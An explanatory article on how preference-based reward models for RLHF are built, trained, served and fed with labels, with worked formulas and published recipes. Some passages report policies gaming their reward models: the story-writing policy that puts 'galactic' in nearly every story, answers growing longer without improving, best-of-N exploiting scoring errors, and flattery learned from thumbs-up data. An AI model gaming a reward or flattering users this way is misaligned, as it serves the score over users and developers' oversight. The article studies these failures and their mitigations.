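# How preference-based reward models are built, maintained and verified at scale

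## What is a preference-based reward model?

A preference-based reward model is a neural network that estimates which answers people would prefer. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, or often another AI model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The trained network can then score answers that nobody has judged. Developers mainly use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

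Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards. The system being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over all possible answers to a given prompt.

The method predates the chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to teach software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Five years later, OpenAI applied it to its language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that work and sets out the sequence of steps that most later descriptions of RLHF follow.

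### Why people compare answers instead of scoring them

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. For some tasks a programmer can write one down, and Atari games already have a score. But for a robot learning to scramble an egg, an example from Christiano and colleagues, it is unclear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would capture success. A robot trained on a rough formula tends to score well on it without doing what the programmer wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but people can't demonstrate some behaviours, such as how to move a robot with many joints and an inhuman body. Having a person reward every attempt would take far too much of their time when training requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

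Their solution was to collect a small number of human judgements, fit a network to them, and use the network to compute the reward from then on. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 such choices, made in under an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments.

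Preference-based reward models are trained on comparisons rather than numerical scores mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons helped the network itself, by training some reward models on the true numerical scores instead. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of data was consistently better.

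Comparisons also suit language because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Politeness, tone and creativity also have no single correct answer that a labeller could supply. But a comparison is only relative, so when both answers are wrong, the label records which was less wrong.

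### One round of RLHF

InstructGPT is a convenient example because Ouyang and colleagues published the details. They first hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model was a reasonable starting point and became the reference policy, against which they measured how far later training had moved the model.

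For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers sampled from the models from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Each comparison is a preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label for the one the labeller preferred.

They then fitted the reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters, to these pairs. Finally, they used it to train the policy. The policy answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that had no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raised the probability of the answers that scored well. PPO limits how much any single update can change the policy.

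Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers, fitting a new reward model and training the policy again. In the InstructGPT work, most comparisons still used answers from models trained only on demonstrations.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers who had contributed no training data showed about the same preference. However, these evaluations relied on the same kind of judgement used to train the reward model, made by people from the same contracting firms.

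### Turning comparisons into scores

A comparison yields one bit of information and a reward is a number, so something has to connect them. Nearly all reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as the exponential of a reward r, the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B for prompt x is

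P(A beats B | x) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess players will recognise the idea. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Training looks for the network that makes the observed choices most probable. In practice this means minimising, on average over all preference pairs, the loss

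loss = −ln σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(1.0), or 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. Had the labeller chosen the other answer, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to each score is one minus the probability of the observed choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Surprising labels therefore change the network most, including those that are surprising because they are mistakes.

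A reward gap of 1.0 between two answers predicts that about 73 of 100 judgements will favour the higher-scoring one. The gap reflects how often judges prefer that answer, and only indirectly how much better it is. If every judge prefers answer A, even slightly, the formula gives a very large gap.

The formula also implies that the chance of human error approaches zero as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues doubted this was true of their raters, so they assumed that 10% of judgements were coin flips, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 0.95.

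The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability and loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. More generally, comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). A score of 1.2 on a poem and 0.2 on an answer to a legal question is therefore no evidence that the poem was the better piece of work. The zero point is also arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

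The formula assumes that people's choices reflect one stable number per answer. *Lecture 8*, from the teaching material published with Lambert's book, lists ways people violate that assumption, such as when their preferences change with how the question is framed.

### Training the policy without letting it drift too far

Given a reward model, the obvious plan is to make the policy's average reward as high as possible. The trouble is that the reward model learned from a limited sample of answers, and a policy that moves far from that sample can find answers that score well for bad reasons. Pushed hard enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

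maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, y is an answer drawn from π, and E is the average over prompts and answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of π's probability of producing an answer to π_ref's, averaged over answers drawn from π. The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify each additional nat of divergence.

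This problem has an exact solution, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, and Chen and colleagues both give:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one.

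Suppose the two answers from before are the only possible ones and the reference policy gives each half the time. The best policy then gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. The result also depends on how often the reference policy gives each answer. If it gives one answer a thousand times less often than another, the rarer answer needs a reward lead of about 6.9β to become equally likely under the best policy, because ln 1000 is about 6.9. That lead is large with β = 1, but with β = 0.1 it is 0.69, less than the gap in the example. A weak penalty therefore lets a small scoring error promote an answer that the reference policy would almost never give.

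Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. Algorithms such as PPO approach the solution by sampling answers and adjusting the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular newer algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 16. Subtracting the average also cancels the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt.

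Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to express the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's, plus a term in Z(x) that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss for training the policy itself, with the reward implicit in the policy.

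A reward model can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The method works with almost any policy, but it requires generating N answers for every one the user sees. It also relies on the reward model as much as training does, and Liu and colleagues warn that a larger N makes it easier to find an answer that exploits the reward model's errors.

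### Scalar models, generative models and their rivals

The reward models discussed so far are scalar, meaning they output one number per answer. According to Lambert, developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the last word-piece of the answer into a score. That state is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. If developers trained only the added layer, they would be doing logistic regression on the difference between the lists for the two answers being compared. They usually train the whole network, so the numbers in these lists change along with the weights the layer gives them.

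A generative reward model writes its verdict as text. It receives the prompt, the candidate answers and instructions for judging, often reasons in writing, and then names a winner or gives a grade. Some are general-purpose language models prompted to judge, and others are specially trained as judges. A person can read the model's reasons, whereas a scalar score comes with none, but it is less clear how useful those reasons are. *RubricBench* (2026) argues that such judges, when unconstrained, often invent criticisms to justify an already biased verdict.

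Verifiable rewards come from a program and involve no learned judgement. The program runs unit tests on code, or compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and returns pass or fail. This removes the noise of human opinion, but only where a clear right answer exists, as *RubricHub* (2026) notes. Even then, developers may also care about style or length, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, and a correctness check measures neither.

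Rubrics extend checking to tasks without a right answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria, such as whether a medical reply mentions when to see a doctor. A language model grades the answer on each criterion, and a formula combines the grades into one reward. The grader may be the same kind of system as a generative reward model, but it applies a standard somebody has written down, whereas a preference model infers its standard from choices.

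By 2026 these alternatives had replaced preference reward models for much of the work. In October of that year, Baldo and colleagues described verifiable rewards as the standard for mathematics and code, in part because developers can train against them for much longer before the results deteriorate. Preference reward models now serve mainly open-ended work: creative writing, advice, counselling and tone. Rubrics are an alternative there too, but a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, and experts can find even that hard to apply. Baldo and colleagues cite a finding that psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated model answers with a shared, calibrated rubric. They argue for keeping preference models because people's choices carry information that nobody has managed to write down. This seems plausible, and Liu and colleagues similarly treat verifiable rewards as a complement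 to RLHF, not a replacement.

### What people want, what the model scores, what the policy does

Liu and colleagues distinguish three things that can diverge from one another: the true value of an answer to people, which nobody observes directly; the learned reward, also called the proxy reward, which is the reward model's estimate of that value; and the policy that results from training against that estimate.

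Preference labels already differ somewhat from what people want. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values more broadly. The labellers had not written most of the prompts and could misread what a user wanted. The researchers also deliberately had them put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the researchers really cared about. Even a reward model that predicted every training label perfectly would therefore have learned something other than the stated goal.

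The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held out from training, which measures only how well its scores match the labels. A policy in training soon produces answers unlike any the labellers saw, and the reward model may be less accurate on those.

The scores of individual answers also don't show how the policy behaves overall. Baldo and colleagues trained a language model to write short stories against a reward model built from human preferences between stories. The score kept rising, but by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and results on a separate creative-writing benchmark, itself only an estimate of quality, had fallen from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. A single story about a galactic empire may well deserve a high score, but a reward model that scores one story at a time cannot detect that the stories are too alike. Repeated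 patterns also appeared in the reasoning that the policy wrote before its answers, even though the reward model never scored that reasoning.

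## How did building a reward model become a repeatable pipeline?

In 2017 researchers built a new reward model for each game or robot. By 2023 Meta was collecting comparisons in weekly batches and refitting its reward models as new batches arrived, and by 2026 Amazon could train a policy against a reward model it had downloaded. The Bradley-Terry loss stayed nearly the same, but developers changed how they gathered comparisons and could leave more of the remaining work to programs or other teams.

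### What people did by hand, 2017 to 2023

Christiano and colleagues had already automated the choice of what to label. Their system trained several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, then sent people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. On some tasks, this made the results worse. The researchers still defined each task by hand in one or two sentences, and each new task required a new reward model and up to five hours of human comparisons.

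*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used labels bought from the company Scale AI. A program sent Scale a prompt with four possible continuations, and Scale returned its labeller's choice. The researchers explained what they wanted through written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. Labellers and researchers agreed too rarely for easy quality control, and the trained policy wrote summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers considered fairly poor.

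In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues responded by doing much more by hand. They compared many summaries themselves before writing any instructions. They built their own labelling website, explained their choices to new labellers on practice examples, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers also had to write down what a summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

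The team trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels collected so far, starting with about 10,800 comparisons. It had no systematic plan for which policies' answers to label next and chose whatever seemed best at the time. It did add a check that could be repeated indefinitely. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and human-written ones, so a change in how often labellers chose the model's summaries would show that their standards were drifting.

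For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues took most prompts from OpenAI's customers. They used programs to remove near-duplicates and personal information, keep at most 200 prompts per customer, and put each customer's prompts entirely in either the training or the test data. Labellers had to write the first prompts themselves, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

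The team also had to learn how to train on rankings. When it shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs for a prompt together solved this, and it meant running the network once per answer instead of once per pair. The team chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model because it saved computation and because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

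*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model, describes a process much closer to a repeatable pipeline. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 22 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues released, and set aside 1,000 from each batch for testing. As the data grew, Meta trained better reward models and used them to train five successive versions of the policy. In each round, it used new comparisons of the latest policy's answers to keep the reward model accurate on those answers.

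Meta's researchers still settled much of the process by trial and error. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict, and they experimented extensively with the mixture of data for each. Labellers recorded how strong each preference was. On its own test set, the helpfulness model correctly predicted 80.7% of the choices marked "significantly better", but only 54.7% of those marked as negligibly better or unsure, which is barely above chance.

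### The stages of a current pipeline

A developer building a reward model in 2026 can divide the work into eight stages. The table lists practices from published recipes and a few checks based on what each stage produces.

| Stage | Output | Checks that a program can run |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Prompts for training and testing | Duplicates, personal information, overlap with benchmark questions |
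| Sampling of answers | Two or more answers per prompt, with the model that wrote each | Empty or unfinished answers, differences in length |
| Labelling | A preference for each pair, sometimes with its strength | Agreement between labellers, drift on repeated comparisons |
| Filtering | A smaller or reweighted set of preference pairs | Ties, broken records, effect on held-out accuracy |
| Choice of base model | A language model to turn into a reward model | Benchmark scores of trial reward models |
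| Training | A reward model | Loss and accuracy on held-out pairs |
| Release tests | A decision to use the reward model or not | Benchmark accuracy, a short trial of policy training |
| Serving | Rewards for the policy's new answers | Delays, extreme scores, growing answer length |

Programs handle the form of the data well, but it is harder to check whether the labels express what the developer wants. As the experience of 2019 shows, labellers can consistently apply a standard that the researchers don't share. Filtering is gradually becoming more automatic. For example, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) automatically weights training examples in preference data, which it describes as noisy and often labelled by language models.

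When reward models were small, serving them was hardly a separate stage. Apple's report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which some machines generate answers with the current policy while others update it. The reward can come from a reward model on a remote server or from another source, such as running code. The rest of the training system then depends only on where it sends an answer and what kind of score it gets back. This probably also makes it easier to switch reward models, including to one that somebody else built.

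### Nemotron-Cascade: a reward model built from mostly public parts

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the more complete public recipes. Researchers at NVIDIA released it in December 2025, along with their models and data. They trained language models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, using a 72-billion-parameter scalar reward model for the RLHF stage.

The team trained the reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, two public datasets with human labels. The HelpSteer3 figure excludes pairs that labellers had rated as ties, which the team dropped. That leaves roughly 36,000 pairs that NVIDIA added itself.

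In the additions, Wang and colleagues paired a good answer from a weaker model with a bad answer from a stronger one, the reverse of the usual pattern. If the better answer always came from the stronger model, a reward model could do well by recognising that model's writing. To get the bad answers, they had a language model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off topic, then gave the rewritten prompt to the stronger model, which produced a fluent answer to the wrong question. Asking strong models to make subtle mistakes did not work. The team checked the rewritten prompts both by hand and with a language model.

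The training was more conventional. The team started from the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, added a scoring layer and made one pass through the data, as Stiennon and colleagues and Meta had done. More passes gave worse results. The team chose among candidate reward models mainly by their scores on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs, although the highest-scoring model didn't always produce the best policy.

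Wang and colleagues also restricted what the reward model had to score. Unfamiliar prompts often made policy training unstable, so they reused prompts from the reward model's training data. They excluded mathematics and competitive programming, for which later stages had verifiable rewards. In an early experiment that included mathematics prompts, the policy's score on a mathematics competition fell by 2%. They gave the reward model only the final answer, without the reasoning before it. A separate rule gave any answer that mixed languages a score 10 points below the lowest in the batch.

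At each step the policy generated eight answers to each of 128 prompts, and training ran for about 800 steps. The reward model therefore scored about 819,000 answers, roughly ten for every comparison in its training data.

### Rufus-Air: a reward model off the shelf

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) skipped most of these stages in *Rufus-Air*. Their recipe, published by Amazon in September 2026, trains an open 106-billion-parameter model in eight steps, without commissioning new human labels. For RLHF, the team used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public scalar reward model whose developers had assembled its training data using their own method.

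Amazon still had to choose prompts, so it used the Skywork model to score the existing answers in three public preference datasets. During policy training on HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, even though that dataset had the widest average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Prompts that had complicated instructions or called for using tools were also unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether an answer met all the requirements.

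Training on the unfiltered version of HH-RLHF, an older dataset of mostly short conversations, noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. The dataset worked better after the team removed records with missing or degenerate answers. The final run used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but none of its human preferences, because the Skywork model supplied all the rewards.

The policy's answers had grown longer during earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, so the team added a length penalty. It lowers the score of an overlong answer only if that score is positive. This rule is slightly odd because comparisons don't fix the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward. Even the preferred answers in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23, and an answer with that score would not be penalized at any length. The policy's own answers may well have scored higher, which would have made this less of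 a problem.

Arena-Hard v2 uses a language model, rather than people, to compare answers with those of an older GPT-4. The policy's win rate on this benchmark rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, though the official version of the same base model still did better on creative writing, at 60.3%. Scores on the instruction-following and mathematics benchmarks that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

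NVIDIA ran RLHF before its other reinforcement learning stages and Amazon ran it last. Wang and colleagues found that RLHF made answers less wordy and repetitive, which helped later training in mathematics and code. Chang and colleagues wanted to limit how long the policy trained against a reward that it could exploit. Both arguments seem reasonable, but the projects differ in too many other ways to tell from their results which order is better.

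### How much other developers disclose

Detail of this kind is unusual. Chang and colleagues write that accounts of post-training, the work done after a model's initial training, often resemble system cards, which are developers' published summaries of a model's abilities and risks. They say the details that a team would need "are the least disclosed". Wang and colleagues similarly complain that DeepSeek released a model that can either answer at once or reason first, but did not explain how it had combined the two. In its own account, Amazon acknowledges that some of its conclusions come from experience in training rather than controlled comparisons.

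NVIDIA has published the clearest sequence of reports. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a 235-billion-parameter generative reward model on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety examples and part of a public dataset of chatbot comparisons. It gives the batch size (128 prompts with eight written judgements each) and the benchmarks used to track progress. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) adopts the same model and data. Three months after recommending a scalar model, NVIDIA had switched its Cascade recipe to a generative one that compares every pair of answers to a prompt. The *Nemotron 3 Nano* report justifies generative models by citing findings that they generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce reward hacking.

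*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of character chatbots in production, describes two models trained from the same 70-billion-parameter base. One scores each answer separately and supplies the reward during policy training. The other compares two answers and picks the better one, which gives the developers a second check when they evaluate the policy. They report that using both helps limit reward hacking.

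### Why generative reward models cost more to run

A scalar reward model runs once per answer, whereas a generative model runs once for every word-piece it writes, and it may write several paragraphs before its verdict. If it judges answers in pairs, n answers make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, as with the InstructGPT rankings, so a group of eight needs 28 judgements and a group of 16 needs 120. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the answer shown first, doubles these figures.

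Some developers reduce the number of comparisons. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which concerns software engineering agents, borrows the Swiss system from chess tournaments, where players meet in a limited number of rounds. This cuts the comparisons for a group of eight attempts from 28 to 20, and a Bradley-Terry fit converts the results into a score for each attempt. Other developers reduce the time training spends waiting for judgements. *RRC* (2026) runs several copies of the generative model in parallel and lets policy training continue while judgements are still arriving.

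The extra expense of a generative model can improve accuracy, depending on the model's size and training. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative models improved substantially up to 32 billion, while scalar models gained little even at 70 billion. Wang and colleagues' scalar models kept improving on RewardBench up to 72 billion parameters, so whether scalar models stop benefiting from size may depend on the test. Generative models also need training for this task. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an off-the-shelf model agreed with a reference judge's preferences between stories 60.0% of the time, and training raised this to 83.2%.

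### IRPM: scoring answers one at a time

In *IRPM*, first released in January, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the written reasoning without comparing every pair of answers. Their generative model reads one answer at a time, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10, so eight answers need eight judgements. Such a model is hard to train because people have supplied plenty of comparisons but few consistent scores for single answers.

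The method, intergroup relative preference modelling, avoids this problem by comparing groups of scores. The model samples a new critique each time, so it can give the same answer different scores. For each human-labelled pair, it therefore critiques and scores the preferred answer four times and the rejected answer four times. Suppose the preferred answer gets 8, 7, 6 and 5, an average of 6.5, and the rejected answer gets 7, 6, 4 and 3, an average of 5. A score for the preferred answer receives a reward of +1 if it is above the rejected answer's average, and −1 otherwise. The scores of 8, 7 and 6 therefore receive +1, and the score of 5 receives −1. A score for the rejected answer receives +1 if it is below 6.5, so only the 7 receives −1.

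GRPO, which rewards each output relative to its group, then makes the successful critiques and scores more likely. Where labellers expressed a strong preference, Song and colleagues required a wider gap between the scores before giving a reward of +1. They also tried using the Bradley-Terry probability directly as the reward, but that version collapsed, apparently because the model could always increase its reward by pushing the scores further apart, even when they were already in the right order.

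They trained on about 21,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, leaving out very long examples and those with weak preferences. Including the weak preferences lowered average benchmark accuracy by 2.2 points. In 2020, by contrast, Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than others but still better to keep. The projects used different tasks and training methods, so neither result supports a general rule.

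Song and colleagues measured the cost of three reward models built from the same 32-billion-parameter base model, with the same data and hardware. The pairwise model followed an existing method, RM-R1.

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy | Total | Reward computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 21 hours | 38 hours | 59 hours | 133 seconds |
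| Generative, pairwise | 60 hours | 108 hours | 168 hours | 560 seconds |
| Generative, IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 129 hours | 210 seconds |

IRPM took longer to train than the pairwise model, but it saved more time in use than the extra training took. A team that trained several policies against the same reward model would presumably save more, since it would spend the 82 training hours only once. The scalar model still took by far the least time, less than half of IRPM's total.

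In a comparison on the same data, IRPM averaged 77.1% accuracy on two benchmarks, nearly matching a pairwise generative model's 77.7% and beating a scalar model's 71.6%. However, IRPM gave both answers exactly the same score in 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging eight scores per answer reduced ties to 0.47% and raised accuracy across four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, close to the best pairwise model's 81.8%. But scoring eight answers this way takes 64 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 28. With eight scores per answer, IRPM needs fewer judgements than pairwise comparison only when there are more than 17 answers.

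Song and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with IRPM, which raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, from 47.9% to 54.0%. This is good evidence that the rewards were useful for questions with right answers, but weaker evidence that they would be useful for advice or creative writing, where developers rely on preference models most.

### What standardisation gains and what it risks

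Reusing existing data and reward models saves time. Stiennon and colleagues had to recruit and train labellers before they could fit a model, whereas Amazon added an RLHF stage using public prompts and somebody else's reward model. Shared data also makes methods easier to compare. NVIDIA, Amazon, and Song and colleagues all worked with HelpSteer3, and the accuracy comparison between scalar, pairwise and IRPM models would mean much less if each had been trained on different labels.

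Sharing datasets and reward models can also spread mistakes. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) examines a reward model that learned to rely on surface cues because they predict which answer is labelled as preferred in its training data, an earlier public preference dataset from Skywork. Another team training on the same pairs would probably get a model that relies on similar cues. It is also fairly safe to infer that policies trained separately against one downloaded reward model will tend to exploit the same faults. But outsiders can examine a public reward model and warn its other users, which they can't do with a private one.

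Standardisation probably also means that fewer people read the data. Amazon's team could train its policy without reading any of the comparisons behind its rewards. Its tests were useful for showing which prompts the reward model handled badly, but they were less likely to show that the comparisons reflected a standard of quality the team would have rejected on reading them. In 2019, researchers discovered that kind of mismatch because they looked at the summaries and disagreed with the labellers. Stiennon and colleagues' figures also suggest how much judgements can depend on close reading. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

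## Where do millions of preference labels come from, and how are bad ones removed?

The Skywork reward model that Amazon downloaded was trained on 26 million preference pairs. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) estimates that human labels cost $1.30 a pair, so paying people to label all of them would have cost about $34 million. It would also have taken about 200 years at the pace of Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). Developers therefore get most labels from cheaper sources, mainly users and language models, and use a much smaller number of human labels to decide which of the others to trust.

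### Paid annotators and specialists

HelpSteer3, used in several of the recipes above, is one of the better documented human datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 6,400 annotators compared answers from 17 language models. Just under half of the dataset's 40,476 pairs are for general requests, and the rest concern science, code or languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions, work experience for code and fluency for the other languages. They could search the web but not use language models.

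NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. It then kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, averaged them and rounded the result. It discarded a pair if those three differed by more than two points, or if any annotator thought neither answer was valid. Suppose five annotators give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest are 1, 2 and 2, which average about 1.67, so the final label is 2 in favour of the second answer, although two of the five annotators preferred the first.

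NVIDIA reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But it calculated this after dropping the outlying judgements, which would raise agreement even if the labels were random. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappa for the unfiltered judgements in two similar datasets: 0.389 for HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, and 0.268 for MultiPref. These annotators were doing somewhat different tasks, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. Still, the 0.89 is weak evidence of how often two HelpSteer3 annotators agreed before filtering. The filtered figures are also almost the same for science (0.894), code (0.897) and general requests (0.896), so they don't show whether specialists agree more.

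Specialists still judge answers by the standard in their instructions. NVIDIA asked its code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels chose the correct program 54.8% of the time on a benchmark where only correctness counts, barely better than guessing. Length is another common problem. The reward model trained on the English labels picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer.

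### Users' reactions in real conversations

Chatbot users comment on answers without being asked or paid. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used such comments from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to train a reward model without preference pairs. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

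WildReward learns from users' reactions to answers, which a language model sorted into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. Dropping most of the unclear reactions in the middle left 186,000 answers with labels from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probability that an answer's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, then adds the three probabilities to 1. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Because all answers share one scale, these scores should be comparable across prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry scores. On held-out conversations, WildReward distinguished satisfied from dissatisfied users better than the conventional reward models in the comparison.

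Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the dataset. Without the corrections, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test pairs where the model should score a refusal higher, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests, where it should score a helpful answer higher. So the corrections seem to have made the model favor refusals somewhat too much. A few hundred labels probably had such a large effect because little else in the data showed when refusing was right.

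The 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below the best conventional model's 95.1%. It beat all the conventional models on a test where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted, scoring 69.7% against 62.8% for the next best. Training on the same number of examples from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to pick DPO training pairs from a policy's latest answers. The policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using an older reward model. They did not test WildReward in reinforcement learning.

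Users' reactions measure answer quality only indirectly. WildReward treats a relevant follow-up question as a good sign, but people also ask follow-up questions when an answer is unclear. People also like flattery, which became a problem for OpenAI when it trained on thumbs-up data from ChatGPT. Some complaints are personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions being vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to filter for complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question, and it accepted only 47.9% of the complaints.

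Votes on public forums appear to be a worse source of preference labels. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit comment scores, and all three performed worse than their untrained baselines. Reddit scores partly reflect humour and how many people saw a comment.

### Language models as judges

Language models are by far the cheapest judges. Banerjee and colleagues had one model write conversations with two possible answers. Another model chose between the answers 32 times, seeing them in random order, and the majority vote became the label. Each labeled pair cost about one cent for general requests and two cents for summaries. Nearly all of that was spent on judging, at a few hundredths of a cent per vote.

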